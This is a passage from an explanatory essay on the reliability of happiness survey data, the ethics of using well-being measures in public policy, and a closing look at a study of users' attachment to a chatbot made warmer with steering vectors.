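One requirement is that people whose lives haven't changed should give much the same answer when asked again. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*) asked American online workers 33 questions about their well-being over the past year, on scales from 0 to 100, and repeated some in a later survey. Their results imply that at least about a quarter of the variation between people's ratings was temporary, so the test-retest correlation was at most about 0.75. Real changes in people's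 lives can't explain much of this, since the surveys were typically only weeks apart.

Such errors matter a great deal for one person's answer but very little for a large average. When the same workers rated simple things, such as how dark a circle was, quirks of the person and the question typically moved a rating by about 16 points. Errors of that size would typically move the average of 1,000 people's ratings by about half a point (16/√1,000).

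Context effects don't average out, because they push everyone's answers in the same direction. In their 2023 review, Benjamin and colleagues quote Angus Deaton's warning about the Cantril ladder. People rated their own lives much lower when interviewers asked about the state of the country first, and the difference was large enough to compromise the ladder as a way of tracking national well-being. If a pollster removed the political question, reported well-being could rise even though actual well-being hadn't changed.

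The psychologist William Pavot thinks context effects are usually minimal, but Deaton's example shows they can be large. In the 2012 study of imaginary decisions, a smaller context effect probably widened the gap between choices and happiness answers when the same people answered both questions. Survey designers can measure these effects by randomising the order of questions, and may reduce them by putting a neutral question in between.

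### When answers give only an order

Someone who is "very happy" is happier than someone who is "pretty happy", but the answers don't show by how much. To calculate an average, researchers have to give each answer a number, and the numbers they choose can determine which group has the higher average. The two groups in this table are invented.

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, coded 0, 1, 2 | Average, coded 0, 1.5, 2 |
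|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.275 |

Group B is happier on average if the two steps are equal, but group A is happier if the lower step is three times as large as the upper one. A has 15 percentage points more people who are at least pretty happy, while B has 20 points more who are very happy. A's average is therefore higher when 0.15 times the lower step exceeds 0.20 times the upper step, that is, when the lower step is more than a third larger than the upper one.

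If one group has a larger share of people at or above every step of a happiness scale, it has the higher average score under any coding that gives higher answers higher numbers. But *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that this doesn't establish that the group is happier on average, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy.

Suppose 40% of group C are very happy, 50% are pretty happy and 10% are not too happy, compared with 30%, 50% and 20% of group D. C looks happier whatever numbers we give the three answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers. Now suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100, and "pretty happy" covers everything from 40 to 70. If the people in C are near the bottom of each range, at 72, 42 and 5, their average is 50.3. If the people in D are near the top, at 95, 68 and 35, their average is 69.5. A researcher who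 assumes nothing about the spread within each answer can be sure that one group is happier only if everyone in it gives a higher answer than everyone in the other.

Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. They can then estimate each group's mean and variance from its answers. Bond and Lang show that the ranking can still be reversed unless the variances are exactly equal.

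Suppose the estimated happiness X has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 in group E, and a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1.44 in group F. E seems happier. But the answers would be the same if the true measure of happiness were e^X, because e^X puts people in the same order as X. When X is normal with mean m and variance s², the average of e^X is exp(m + s²/2). That gives exp(1.00) = 2.72 for E and exp(1.12) = 3.06 for F, so F now has the higher average. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where F has more people because its members' happiness varies more. If the group with the higher mean also had the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale could reverse the ranking.

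Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without assuming how happiness is distributed. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that some well-known results depend on whether happiness is assumed to follow a normal or a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of happiness is normally distributed). For example, this assumption determines whether Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighborhoods, appears to have made people happier.

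### How uneven the steps would have to be

A reversal may be possible but implausible. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue that people treat the steps on a response scale as roughly equal. They found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables in German data.

Reversals are possible when something affects happy and unhappy people differently. Groups A and B are an example, because B has more people at both extremes. Researchers can check for this by comparing the groups at every step of the scale.

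Kaiser and Vendrik tested Bond and Lang's concern about the spread within each answer using a Dutch survey in which the same people rated their happiness on both 1–10 and 1–100 scales. Among people who gave the same answer out of 10, demographic groups differed little in their average answer out of 100. This makes cases like groups C and D unlikely on a ten-point scale, but it is weaker evidence about scales with three or four verbal answers, where each answer covers a wider range.

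Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, went further by measuring how uneven people's steps are, and then how uneven they would have to be to overturn published results. Their measure is

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. The coding 0, 1.5, 2 has a C of 0.5, but the ranking of groups A and B already flips at a C of about 0.14.

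In a survey from April 2026, added in a revision of the study, 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, after corrections for low effort and for people who had meant to space the numbers equally. About 36% said they had meant to space them equally, and very few had a C above 0.5. Careless placement may explain some of the remaining unevenness, since numbers left at their random starting positions would give a C of about 0.3. Most other methods gave values between 0.12 and 0.17. In one of them, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units.

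Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers, with 28,522 estimates in all. The table shows how many results could be overturned if the answers were unevenly spaced. The rows on significance cover only the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions.

| Result | Any spacing that keeps the order | Mild unevenness (C up to about 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate changes sign | 60% | 25% |
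| A significant estimate (at the 5% level) becomes insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| An insignificant estimate becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The estimates that change sign are mostly ones that were already too imprecise to support a conclusion. Mildly uneven spacing reversed the sign of almost none of the papers' main estimates that were significant at the 5% level. Of the estimates significant at the 0.1% level, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any spacing. But about 85% of estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance if the spacing were mildly uneven. A happiness result that only just reaches significance is therefore weak evidence.

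These figures are worst cases because they assume that everyone shares the spacing most damaging to the result. In the survey, people's spacings were uneven in different ways, so some of the unevenness should cancel out in a large sample. Other survey questions have the same problem. In leading economics journals, some spacing could reverse 41% of estimates about well-being, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

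The relative size of two effects is much less secure. Across nine papers, the harm of unemployment was on average between 2 and 5 times the benefit of a one-unit rise in log income, depending on which mildly uneven steps between answers the researchers assumed. In American data, the income needed to make up for unemployment was about $226,000 a year with equal steps, but ranged from $186,000 to $312,000 with a C of up to 0.2. Well-being valuation depends on this kind of ratio, so its prices should come with a range that reflects uneven steps as well as sampling error.

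### Medians and response times

Some economists avoid the problem of spacing by comparing medians, because the middle person in a group stays the same under any relabelling that keeps people in order. But the median reveals little when there are only three answers. The middle person in both A and B is "pretty happy", so to find out which group's middle person is happier, researchers again need assumptions about how happiness is spread among people who give that answer.

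Medians are also harder to use in policy. A programme that helped only the most miserable tenth of people might not change the median, so a cost-benefit analysis that used medians might record no gain.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use response times as evidence of how much happiness varies among people who give the same answer. People tend to take longer to choose when they are close to indifferent, and the paper's online experiment found the same pattern with survey questions. Someone who quickly answers "happy" is probably well above the border with "unhappy", while someone who hesitates is probably near it. If two groups have the same share of "happy" answers, but many more of those answers are quick in one group, that group probably has more very happy people.

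The method works best when a question has only two possible answers, because someone who hesitates before choosing a middle answer could be close to the answer above or the one below. Standard surveys don't provide response times, but computerised surveys can collect them at almost no cost. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the approach to other things that researchers can't observe directly, such as how much someone would pay for a product.

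### When people use the scale differently

Even if each person treated every step on the scale as equal, people could still use the scale differently. Suppose Iris only gives answers from 40 to 60, while Omar uses everything from 10 to 90. Iris's 55 and Omar's 70 are both three-quarters of the way up the range each person uses, so the two answers can express the same level of happiness. An improvement worth a tenth of each person's range would add 2 points to Iris's rating and 8 to Omar's.

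There is some reason to expect people to use scales in the same way. *The comparability of subjective scales* proposes that people interpret a scale as they expect others to, because they want to be understood. This is plausible for a familiar scale such as 0 to 10, but people can only guess how others use it.

Benjamin and colleagues used *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone, to measure differences in how people use rating scales. In some, people rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region on a map was. In others, called vignettes, they rated an imagined situation, such as having a certain ability to remember things. Someone who rates every circle darker than other people do probably tends to give high numbers.

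The study covered 3,358 people and 18 calibration questions. Two numbers, a *shifter* and a *stretcher*, describe each person's use of the scale. Leaving out random error, the model is

rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (w − 60)

Here w is the average rating people would give the same situation. The shifter moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together. Shifters had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average rating for a situation is 80, someone with a shifter of zero would rate it 68 with a stretcher of 0.4 and 92 with a stretcher of 1.6.

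People vary a lot in how they use the rating scale. Correcting for this barely changed how life satisfaction varied with income, marriage, employment and other characteristics, but it did change several results for anxiety. The average rating of life satisfaction was near 70, and different groups used that part of the scale in much the same way. The average for being free of anxiety was near 55, where groups' use of the scale differed more.

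Correcting the answers mattered most for estimates of inequality in well-being. It cut the variance of people's ratings by more than half, with about four-fifths of the reduction coming from removing random errors and the rest from adjusting for differences in scale use. Studies that measure inequality from raw answers may therefore greatly exaggerate it. Studies that express effects in standard deviations make them look too small, by a factor of roughly 1.5, because the raw standard deviation is inflated.

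Tests with height and weight suggest that the correction works. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and also reported their height in feet and inches. If the ratings reflected only real height, the standardised coefficient between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

However, height is much easier to judge than happiness. The correction assumes that people who give high numbers for circles also do so for their lives, which is only partly true. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. Vignettes about life satisfaction could capture the rest, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives, and a happy person might then rate the vignette too high. The correction also puts everyone's answers on the average person's scale,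 which may not have equal steps.

Some people also use only a few of the available numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington Leigh (2024) finds that less educated people do this more and that it biases estimates of how education and income affect life satisfaction. Correcting this bias raises the estimated effect of income. Well-being valuation would then put lower prices on goods, unless their estimated effects rose as well.

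### Adaptation or a new way of using the scale

People can also change how they use a scale. In a 1978 study, lottery winners rated their happiness about as high a year after winning as people who hadn't won. The usual interpretation is that the winners adapted to being rich, but they may still have been happier and just needed a better life than before to give the same rating.

Researchers can test whether people's use of the scale has changed by asking them to rate their past again. Suppose a man rates his life at 7, has an accident that leaves him disabled, falls to 4 and is back at 7 two years later. He then rates his life before the accident again. If he still says 7, he has probably adapted to his disability rather than changed how he uses the scale. If he now says 9, his scale has changed, and his present 7 stands for a worse life than his old 7 did.

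Studies that compare people's old ratings with their new ratings of the same years detect a shift in scale use in some settings but not in others. These studies also rely on memory. Someone might now give a past year a higher rating because they remember it as better than it was, even if they use the scale the same way as before.

One way to reduce this problem is to ask people how they would rate a past period now and how they think they rated it then. Both answers rely on the same memory of the period, so a difference between them suggests that people now use the scale differently. But people may not remember how they used to think about the scale, especially after many years.

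Patients often rate life with their disease higher than healthy people do. If this were only because patients had started giving higher ratings in general, they should also rate life with other diseases higher. A 2008 study by Lacey and colleagues found that they rated other diseases much as healthy people did. This is good evidence that the patients weren't just using the scale differently. They had probably adapted to their own disease or knew more about it, though some may have said they were doing better than they really felt.

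The way people use a scale can also change over weeks, even without a major event. Benjamin and colleagues asked people calibration questions twice, a median of seven weeks apart. Nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers (how widely people spread their ratings) persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifters (how high or low they place their ratings overall) did. Someone whose rating rises by 5 points in two months may therefore be using higher numbers without being any happier.

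### Whose well-being, and over what period

People who use numbers the same way may still be answering different questions. The UCLA Anderson Review's *How-To Guide for Happiness Surveys, Which Increasingly Drive Public Policy* gives the example of a normally happy parent whose child has a temporary problem. When asked how happy they are "taking all things together", the parent could answer about this week or about life in general.

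In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, which Benjamin and colleagues summarise in their review, respondents answered a well-being question and then said which people and what period they had in mind. Their interpretations often differed from what researchers assume. Answers to the standard questions on life satisfaction, happiness and the ladder didn't fit the idea that people sum up their whole lives or expected futures, or the idea that they report only how they feel at present.

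Interpretations also varied between social groups, which could distort comparisons. If mothers think of their whole family when they answer and fathers think mainly of themselves, a child's illness might lower mothers' ratings more than fathers', even if both parents are equally upset.

More precise questions help. "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" came closest to measuring a person's own well-being over a short, recent period. A new question about "your overall personal well-being" did best at getting people to consider only themselves, but it didn't limit their answers to the present. Survey designers therefore have to decide what to measure before choosing the wording. The traditional questions remain useful for tracking trends because they have decades of answers, but researchers should be careful about using them to measure a particular idea of welfare.

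### Which comparisons hold up

Comparing a person with their earlier self avoids many of these problems. If Iris always gives cautious answers, her caution affects both ratings, so a rise from 50 to 55 suggests an improvement even if nobody knows how much happiness each point represents. The main risks are random error and a shift in her scale. Averaging changes over many people is harder. If one person goes from 2 to 4 and another from 9 to 7, their average change in happiness is zero only if the two changes are the same size, and people with wide ranges like Omar's count for more in the average.

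Randomised trials deal with most differences between people, because chance puts similar numbers of cautious and extreme answerers in each group. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates from trials, natural experiments and policy reforms were 17 percentage points less likely to be reversible than estimates for personal characteristics such as education. Among equally precise estimates, the difference was 9 points.

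A trial can still mislead if the treatment changes how people use the scale. For example, a course on gratitude might teach people to give higher numbers without making them happier. Researchers could check for this by asking calibration questions before and after the course, although questions about circles wouldn't reveal a change that affected only how people rate their own lives.

Rankings of groups are reliable when the gap between them is large and appears at every step of the scale. In the American data, unemployed people rate their lives lower than employed people, and no spacing of the ladder's steps could reverse that ranking.

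The gap between men and women shows why passing one test isn't enough. Women rated their lives higher in the same data, and no spacing of the answers could reverse that either. But in Gallup's international survey, women also rated the lives of people in vignettes higher than men did, and correcting for this put women's own ratings below men's. The result also depends on whom interviewers reach. In an American survey about happiness in the past week, men and women who were easy to reach by phone were about equally happy, but among those who were harder to reach, men were happier. Tests have cast doubt on the assumptions behind vignettes, so it's unclear whether the corrected ranking is right, or which sex is happier.

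Rankings of countries have similar problems, and differences in language and culture also affect them. Countries' average happiness ratings are related to the pass marks their schools use, probably because both reflect local habits in giving marks. Such habits are unlikely to explain a large gap between a rich, peaceful country and a poor one at war, but they could explain a gap of a few tenths of a point between two rich countries.

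Adding up gains across people requires the most assumptions. A WELLBY counts a rise from 2 to 3 the same as a rise from 7 to 8. If the steps widened steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top, with a C of 0.174 (the average in Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey), the step from 7 to 8 would be about 2.7 times as large as the step from 2 to 3. If the steps narrowed instead, the ratio would be reversed.

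How much uneven steps on the scale matter depends on whom the programmes help. The two invented programmes cost £1,000 and about £3,200 per WELLBY. If their patients start from similar ratings and use the scale in similar ways, uneven steps affect both programmes about equally, and the cheaper one remains much better value. But if the cheaper programme raises people from 2 to 3 and the other raises people from 7 to 8, steps that widen higher up the scale could shrink the cheaper one's advantage from about 3.2 times to about 1.2 times. Before acting on such a ranking, a ministry should recalculate it with several plausible spacings and check whether the order changes.

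## Is it paternalistic to put measured happiness above choice?

People may object to having a policy imposed on them even if it would raise life satisfaction no matter how a ministry spaces the points on the scale. *Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. A ban on skydiving is paternalistic if its purpose is to keep skydivers from hurting themselves, but a ban on factory smoke isn't, because it protects the neighbors.

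Governments can use happiness data to inform people, value public goods, steer choices or forbid them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Use | Example | Does it override a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | A website tells house hunters how satisfied long-distance commuters are | No |
| Valuing public goods | A ministry works out what quieter roads are worth | No, though it may conflict with what people say they would pay |
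| Steering with a default | An employer gives new staff shorter hours unless they ask for longer ones | No, if asking is easy |
| Steering with a tax | A government taxes a drink that people regret buying | Partly, because people can still buy it but must pay more |
| Forbidding | A government bans the drink | Yes |

In *The use of happiness research for public policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) support the second use. Researchers have already used life satisfaction to value air pollution, airport noise, droughts and floods. The charge of paternalism applies mainly to taxes and bans, but some critics reject the idea behind all these uses, that governments should try to make people happier.

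### Opportunities instead of welfare

The economist Robert Sugden, who wrote with Kahneman about experienced utility, thinks economists should stop advising an imaginary planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare and instead ask what arrangements people could all agree to. He thinks people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. Someone who orders salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday does best in a restaurant that serves both, and this is true without anyone deciding which order was a mistake.

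Oliver (2021) makes a related objection in *An Unhappy Pursuit of Happiness*. "Utility" has had many meanings, from Bentham's pleasure to almost anything in modern economics, and he argues that this is perhaps because people often aren't trying to maximise it. They desire various things, and utility is at most a possible result of getting them. He concludes that, in private decisions, the state should create conditions that help people pursue the life they want.

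In a chapter of Besley and Bucelli's *Wellbeing* (2022), Richard Layard argues that happiness is more basic than other goals. We can explain why health is good by saying that people feel lousy without it, but we can't explain why it matters how people feel, because it just does. This supports the claim that feelings matter for their own sake, but not that nothing else does, since a novelist may be just as unable to say why it matters that her book is good.

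Layard's better reply is that governments pursue many goals and need some way to choose between them. This is a problem for Sugden. A new runway gives travellers more opportunities but takes quiet evenings away from residents, so telling the government to widen opportunities doesn't settle whether to build it. More options can also leave everyone worse off, as when students use an app only because their classmates do.

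The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends steering on different grounds. He thinks governments should use *nudges*, such as defaults and reminders, which leave every option open, to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A navigation app is a simple example, because it helps drivers get where they already want to go and they welcome the help. Sugden doubts that people always have a settled judgment for officials to consult.

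Sunstein accepts that in some hard cases, people would be content afterwards with whichever default they were given. Their own judgment then can't show which default is better. These are good cases for using happiness data, because an employer has to pick some default and nobody has made a choice for the data to override.

### Who decides what counts as well-being?

Layard says he means people's well-being as they judge it themselves, not as "some researcher or civil servant evaluates it". But somebody has to choose which question to ask them, and that choice favors some ideas of a good life over others. Frey and Stutzer point out that some people care most about how life feels as they live it, while others would trust only a judgment made on their deathbed. Some put faith or freedom above happiness of any kind.

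The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius conclude that a government should promote what the people affected see as good for them, rather than assume any theory of well-being. That would mean promoting pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. This view, which they call *pragmatic subjectivism*, doesn't require satisfying every preference. The woman who gives her brother a kidney prefers to do so, but may not think it makes her own life go better. On their view, the government should look to the values she thinks bear on her own well-being.

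By this standard, measures of mood are more paternalistic than measures of life satisfaction. *Life satisfaction theories* explains that if well-being is pleasure, then pleasure is good for you whatever you think about it, but if well-being is satisfaction with your life, you decide what makes your life go well. A government that taxed the anxious novelist's profession to improve her mood would be replacing her standard with its own. It might not impose the tax if it looked at her life satisfaction instead.

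Pragmatic subjectivism works best when a service can treat people differently. A care worker can ask one resident about company and another about privacy. But a council deciding whether a music venue may stay open until 2 a.m. can't satisfy everyone, so it needs some way to weigh a musician's values against those of a neighbor who gets up at five.

Another proposal is to let the people affected help choose the measure. In *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), Singh and Alexandrova argue that well-being policy should be participatory and fit local circumstances, rather than centralised and led by experts. In *Learning Normative Lessons From Behavioural Public Policy for Well-Being Public Policy* (2021), Fabian warns that officials who simply maximise reported well-being might find it easier to help people adapt to bad conditions, for example by paying for anxiety therapy, than to fix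 those conditions. If tenants in damp flats helped design the survey, they would probably want it to include questions about damp.

In *A Happy Choice*, Layard and his co-authors (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) accept part of this. They call life satisfaction the best measure available so far and want a public process through which better ones could replace it. They would publish a list of the estimated effects of policies on life satisfaction, so that critics could propose better estimates. They also suggest asking the public how much extra weight to give to people who are miserable. However, a debate over estimates is mainly open to people who can produce them, so it gives researchers far more influence than tenants.

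Letting every town pick its own measure also has a drawback, because a ministry then can't tell whether a pound does more good in Leeds or in Hull. A reasonable compromise is to use a few common questions everywhere and let each service add questions that its users have chosen, though officials would still have to weigh the answers against each other.

Two other contributors to *Wellbeing* disagree about how officials should do that. According to the editors' summary, Paul Dolan favors using WELLBYs as a single measure and argues that during the COVID-19 pandemic a narrow focus on deaths hid the harm that lockdowns did to particular groups. Johanna Thoma replies that choosing any single measure settles moral questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether inequality in happiness matters more than inequality in opportunities. She would give the public several measures to debate.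 Dolan's example is a strong reason to measure well-being in a crisis, but it doesn't show that officials should consider only well-being.

People may also benefit from taking part in decisions. Frey and Stutzer report that people in Swiss cantons with more extensive rights to vote on laws are more satisfied with their lives, after allowing for many other influences. Comparing Swiss citizens with foreigners, who live under the same laws but can't vote, suggests that citizens value the right to take part as well as the results. This isn't proof, because cantons differ in many ways. But if people do benefit from taking part, a government that tried to maximise happiness without consulting them would deprive them of one source of it.

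### Willingness to pay is a standard too

Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay, uses people's own valuations but doesn't let each person decide for themselves, although critics of happiness measures often assume it does. Suppose a water company can install a filter that serves a whole town, at a cost of £50 a year per household. Half the households would pay £80 for it and half would pay £30. The average is £55, so the filter passes, and half the households have to pay £20 more than it is worth to them.

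This isn't paternalistic, because the company isn't doing it for the good of the reluctant households. Deciding by life satisfaction would not have been paternalistic either. When everyone has to get the same thing, deciding by any measure will impose the decision on somebody.

Willingness to pay also gives more weight to the rich. Suppose the company can afford filters for only one of two neighborhoods. Rich households in the first would pay £80 each, and poor households in the second would pay £30, although cleaner water would benefit both groups equally. Going by willingness to pay, the company would choose the first neighborhood because money matters less to its residents. The legal scholars John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur give this as one reason to replace cost-benefit analysis with a "well-being analysis" that measures effects on people's happiness directly.

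Defenders of willingness to pay can correct for this by giving each pound more weight when it comes from a poorer household. Frijters and colleagues reply that income is a weak indicator of who is badly off. Treating mental illness, for example, mostly helps people who are miserable, but a breakdown by income would show the benefits spread fairly evenly across rich and poor. This is a good reason to report results by people's well-being as well as by their income.

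A government that uses happiness measures to distribute money can also do so in ways that seem unfair. Fabian notes that some poor people are happy and some millionaires are miserable, so a budget that maximized happiness might favor the well-off. That seems wrong if the government gives an unhappy millionaire a tax cut, but much less so if it treats the millionaire's depression.

Frijters and colleagues leave more to voters than their critics sometimes suggest. They take total public spending as given, because elected politicians should decide it. Officials then rank projects by

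(extra happiness) / (net cost)

and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The last project to get funding sets the standard for new proposals. If it produces one WELLBY for every £5,000 (an invented figure), a new project that costs £8,000 per WELLBY fails. This mostly settles how to spend money the government has already raised, and leaves people's private choices alone. But Frijters and colleagues also want to judge taxes and regulations by adding up their effects on everyone's happiness, and there the conflict with choice returns.

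### Evidence of preferences or of experience?

Whether using happiness data overrides people's judgment depends partly on what the survey answers are evidence of. Matthew Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, is sceptical of using happiness surveys for policy, including to price things that have no market. He distinguishes two things the answers might measure: how far people's lives satisfy their preferences and how good their experiences are.

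If people's answers to happiness questions measure their preferences, following those answers isn't paternalistic. But then it seems more natural to ask people which outcomes they prefer, especially since ratings can misstate their priorities, as the medical students' ratings did with prestige.

If answers to happiness surveys measure experience, they can reveal something that choices don't, but they leave out whatever else people care about. They may also be poor evidence of both people's experience and what they care about. A life satisfaction rating involves too much judgment to measure feeling alone, and people don't weigh things the same way when they give one as when they choose.

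Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur avoid this problem by arguing that well-being consists in how people feel. On their view, asking people what they would pay is an indirect way to get forecasts of their feelings, and those forecasts are often wrong. Their position is consistent, but it makes their proposal more paternalistic than Layard's, because they would measure people's well-being by their feelings even when those people think something else matters more to their own lives.

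### When happiness becomes a target

Frey and Stutzer also object that politicians judged by a happiness index will try to manipulate it. A government could leave prisoners or the mentally ill out of the survey, or change how it handles non-responses or weights the questions. If none of that worked, it could publish a new index.

Frey and Stutzer give a precedent from Britain in the 1980s, when unemployment was a major political issue. The government changed the official count from people registered as unemployed to people claiming benefits. After that, every reform that made benefits harder to claim also lowered official unemployment. Frey and Stutzer quote research that found that all but one of the many changes affecting the figures reduced the unemployment count.

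Governments can manipulate other economic statistics too. Some have revised national income figures when their survival depended on the numbers, and some used creative accounting to qualify for the euro. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) argues that national income is still harder to distort than a happiness index. That is plausible, because accountants can check sales and wages against other records, and there are no such records for checking how people rate their own lives.

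If unhappy regions received more money, residents might have a reason to report being less happy than they are. The risk depends on how much one answer changes the result. In a regional survey of 1,000 people, someone who answers 2 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.005 points, so they have little to gain unless many others do the same.

People are much more tempted to misreport their happiness when the answer affects their own payment. Frey and Stutzer imagine courts that award less compensation to accident victims who adapt quickly to their injuries. Victims would then have good reason to claim that they were adapting slowly, so no court should use happiness ratings in that way.

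As a remedy, Frey and Stutzer suggest having an agency as independent as a central bank collect the data, and keeping surveys separate from particular policy decisions. They add that these safeguards remain untested. *Political Economy of Happiness* (2022) puts more trust in competition between political parties, which have an interest in exposing each other's tricks.

Frijters and colleagues concede that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that survey designers can manipulate the results, but argue that an imperfect measure can still be useful, as the QALY has been in health policy. Layard adds that governments have an electoral reason to care about real happiness. In a study of European national elections since 1974, people's life satisfaction predicted the governing parties' vote share better than the state of the economy did.

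If voters respond to how their own lives are going, a rigged index shouldn't win many votes. But it could still help an official whose promotion or budget depends on the index. The objection is therefore strongest against targets for particular departments and regions, and weakest against using anonymous national surveys to estimate the value of clean air.

### A tax on a drink people regret

Suppose a million adults regularly buy a strong energy drink in the evening. They enjoy it, sleep badly and regret it the next morning, but say they would buy it again. The drink harms nobody else. It costs £2, and each person buys 200 cans a year. The government is considering a tax of £1 a can and would share the revenue equally among the buyers. The tax would cut each person's purchases to 120 cans a year. All the figures here are invented, apart from the price of a WELLBY.

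Cost-benefit analysis values things by what people would pay for them. Each buyer pays £120 in tax and gets £120 back. But they give up 80 cans a year that were worth between £2 and £3 each to them, or £2.50 on average, and would have cost £2 each. They lose £0.50 × 80 = £40 each, or £40 million in all, so the tax fails the cost-benefit test.

Now suppose researchers had asked the buyers beforehand whether they wanted to cut down. 600,000 said yes and 400,000 said no. With the tax, life satisfaction rises by 0.05 points in the first group and falls by 0.025 in the second. The total effect each year is

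(600,000 × 0.05) − (400,000 × 0.025) = 20,000 WELLBYs

At HM Treasury's price of £13,000, that is worth £260 million. By the method of Frijters and colleagues, the tax passes easily.

The buyers' answers are less contradictory than they look. Someone who says "I would buy it again" may be predicting what they will do, not saying what they want to do. That prediction is weak evidence that the drink is good for the 600,000 who want to cut down, but much better evidence that it is good for the other 400,000. Their regret may just be grumbling about a bad morning that they accept in exchange for a fun evening.

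Sugden would object to making these 400,000 people pay more for something they want. Haybron and Tiberius would ask how the drink affects the things each buyer values, which might be rest for one and late nights with friends for another. Neither objection applies to a voluntary limit, such as a maximum of two cans a week that buyers could register for and shops would enforce. Sunstein could also support it, since people would sign up only if they thought it would help. Some proposals for AI assistants rely on a similar opt-in setting.

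If a limit helped each person who signed up as much as the tax would, 400,000 sign-ups would produce 20,000 WELLBYs (400,000 × 0.05), the same as the tax, without making anyone else worse off. If more than two-thirds of those who want to cut down signed up, the limit would be better even judged by total happiness alone, so the government should try the limit first.

If fewer people signed up, the tax would produce more happiness, and the government would have to decide whether the extra happiness justified overriding the 400,000. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people could consent to such rules by agreeing on them before anyone knows who will gain. For example, people who know they make certain mistakes might accept legal limits on working hours. Someone with a 60% chance of wanting to cut down would expect to gain 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.02 points from the tax, and might vote for it.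 But real voters already know whether they want to cut down, so a majority could outvote the people who don't.

A ban would be harder to defend than the tax, because it would leave the 400,000 unable to buy the drink at any price.

The government would also have trouble measuring the harm. If life satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a randomised trial would need about 25,000 people with the tax and 25,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 points. To have the same chance of detecting a fall of 0.025 points, it would need about 100,000 in each group. A trial large enough to detect the benefit to people who wanted to cut down could therefore miss the harm to people who didn't. Officials should ask people who don't want to cut down directly what they would lose before treating such a result as a reason for a tax.

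## Do the AI systems people prefer leave them better off?

The people who bought the energy drink enjoyed it in the evening and slept badly afterwards. Training AI assistants on what users like could cause a similar problem. Developers show users or raters pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and use the answers to train a second model to predict their preferences. They then adjust the assistant to give responses that this model scores higher.

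Most of this preference feedback comes from single conversations, so it doesn't directly measure long-term outcomes. It could still predict those outcomes if the responses people like also tend to benefit them. Several recent trials have tested this by following chatbot users for days or weeks.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot, the open model Llama 3.1 70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the chatbot warmer or colder with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector produced more jokes, claims of emotion and personal disclosures, as if the chatbot were seeking a relationship with the user. Subtracting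 it made the replies formal and impersonal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five settings.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. People liked moderate warmth best. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that level.

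Users also became attached. Every week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and users of the warm versions averaged 6 points higher. This sadness rose over the month in every group, but faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by it. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

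Kirk and colleagues measured well-being before and after the month with four standard questionnaires, which covered general well-being (WHO-5), depression and anxiety (PHQ-GAD-4), loneliness (UCLA-8) and social connections (Lubben-6). They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Participants who discussed emotional topics also rated their mood just before and after each conversation.

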